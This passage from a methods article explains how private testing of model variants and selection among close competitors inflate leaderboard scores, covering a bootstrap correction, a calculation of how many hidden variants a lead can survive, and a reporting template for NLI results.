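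The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they describe its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena is defending its own site and many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete there.

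Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets every provider test several variants before release, but the site now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after its release.

New votes serve as a fresh test set. MultiNLI gets no new items, so any inflation from testing private variants stays in the score permanently. On GLUE, a team can likewise drop weak submissions, and it can privately score as many variants as it likes on the public development set.

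### How much selection inflates the top score

Even if every team submits only one model, the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high. As with the best of k runs, the entry in first place is likely to be both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation at every rank, as the expected difference between the score of the entry at that rank and its true accuracy.

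Their method is an m-out-of-N bootstrap. It needs a table that shows how every entry did on each of the N test items.

1. Draw m items at random with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down. Keep all the entries' results on an item together, so that an item that was hard for everyone stays hard for everyone.
2. Score and rank all the entries on these m items.
3. For each rank, take the entry now in that place and subtract its score on the full test set from its score on the m items.
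4. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences for each rank.
5. Multiply each average by √(m/N), because scores on m items are noisier than scores on all N.
6. Subtract the result from the published score at that rank.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw N items instead of m. It would treat the observed gaps between entries as real, although among close competitors they are partly luck. The observed leader would then win too many resamples, and the estimate of the inflation would be too low. Drawing fewer items adds noise, so small gaps have less influence on which entry wins.

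SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, has 500 tasks, so m is 268. A snapshot from February 2026 had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that selection inflated the leaders' scores by 0.90 points, and correcting for this lowers them to 78.3%. The best score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

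Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a 50-task part of LiveBench.

In the middle 80% of the same resamples, each of the two SWE-bench leaders ranked anywhere from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues put neighbouring entries in the same tier if their ranges all have at least one rank in common. The top tier on SWE-bench had 13 entries, and 12 of the 14 benchmarks had more than one entry in the top tier.

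The correction was tested by ranking the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The top entry's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction can also be too large. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart, it subtracted 0.18 points even though selection had almost no effect. It also does not account for inflation from private variants or from tuning on the benchmark.

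### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many private variants a provider tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many the provider could have tried before its lead would stop being convincing.

The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because picking the best of several nearly identical models adds little to the score.

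Let z be the published lead divided by its standard error. The worst case for a false claim is that all k variants are exactly as good as the rival. The probability that the best of them leads by more than z is then

p_k(z) = 1 − E[Φ((z − √r · G)/√(1 − r))^k]

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and G is a standard normal variable for the luck that all the variants share, such as a rival with an unlucky score. For a given G, the variants' leads are independent, so the kth power is the probability that all of them stay below z. The expectation E averages over G. The correlation between two variants' leads is

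r = (1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b)/(2 − 2ρ_b)

where ρ_w is the correlation between the scores of two variants and ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. As r approaches 1, the variants become copies and k stops mattering. The largest k for which p_k(z) is at most 5% is the number of variants the lead can survive. Nobody outside the company knows ρ_w, so Yang and Chen report this number as a curve over possible values. For a family with unequal correlations, they use the lowest one, because a single unusual variant is enough to provide an extra chance of a lucky score.

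They applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had 395 models and six benchmarks. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring entries, the higher entry's lead was too small to be significant, even assuming no hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, while the one-sided test requires 1.64 for significance.

With 395 models in one ranking, entries are bound to have neighbours with similar scores. Entries many places apart may still differ clearly.

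Hidden variants mattered only for the few leads that passed. The top entry's lead was 2.61 standard errors. If every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead would survive up to 17 hidden variants, or only eight after allowing for errors in the estimated inputs. It would survive 27, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the same allowance. On the leaderboard's second version, one lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every check at 27 variants.

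The correlation has to be for the score that determines the ranking. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 over all test items pooled but 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores, because the smaller benchmark caused most of the noise in that average. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92. Whether one entry is judged better than another can therefore depend on which items a researcher treats as independent.

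### Using the two methods for NLI

Neither team studied an NLI leaderboard, but most of the steps apply to one, because both methods need only a record of which items each model got right. Anyone with the entries' predictions can run the bootstrap on MultiNLI's matched development set, where m would be 3,914. Only the leaderboard's operators can run it on the hidden test sets. Resampling whole premises would be safer than resampling single pairs.

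The adjustment would probably be small. Among closely matched entries, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the test set's size, so 0.90 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 0.2 points on 9,815 pairs. This assumes that the NLI leaderboard has about as many entries as SWE-bench Verified and that they are as closely matched. Some neighbouring NLI entries, however, differ by no more than 0.2 points.

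Accounting for hidden variants is simpler on a single MultiNLI section than on the Open LLM Leaderboard, because the score is a plain average over one set of pairs. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.75 between BERT runs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed, and about 0.66 between runs with different pretraining seeds. A team that also varies the architecture should assume a lower correlation. Small benchmarks are again a problem in GLUE's overall average, because RTE and WNLI count as much as MultiNLI but are much noisier.

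The numbers for other leaderboards do not apply here. Neither method accounts for a team that designs each new variant in response to its last test score. If a team chooses its model on separate data and scores only that model on the test set, its score needs no correction for hidden variants.

### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for an invented model, Larch, and an invented baseline. The two released models are A and B from the McNemar example. The team chose its settings on 10,000 pairs held out from MultiNLI's training set and used the matched development set only for the final comparison.

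| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | Larch's training method is better than the baseline's on MultiNLI, and the released Larch model is better than the released baseline |
| Type of system | Single models, not ensembles |
| Search | 20 random settings per method |
| Selection data | 10,000 training pairs, held out by whole premises |
| Checkpoint | Last |
| Final runs | 10 new seeds per method, none excluded |
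| Matched development, mean ± standard deviation over seeds | Larch 84.9 ± 0.24, baseline 84.4 ± 0.24 |
| Difference between methods | 0.5 points; 95% interval 0.3 to 0.7 over seeds, 0.1 to 0.9 over seeds and items |
| Released models | Run with the best score on the selection data: Larch 85.2, baseline 84.6 |
| Difference between released models | 0.61 points; 340 pairs against 280, McNemar p = 0.016 |
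| Other variants scored on the matched development set | None |
| Submissions to the hidden test set | One, after all choices were final |
| HANS, not used for selection | Larch 62.3 ± 1.5, baseline 61.8 ± 1.5; no improvement claimed |
| Published files | Predictions of all 20 final runs on both sets |

If the team had tried other variants of Larch on the matched development set, the number tried would matter a great deal in judging the released model's lead. That lead is 2.41 standard errors, for a one-sided p-value of 0.008. Without any assumption about how similar the variants are, significance at the 5% level requires a p-value below 5% divided by the number of variants tried. The lead would meet that threshold with at most six variants.
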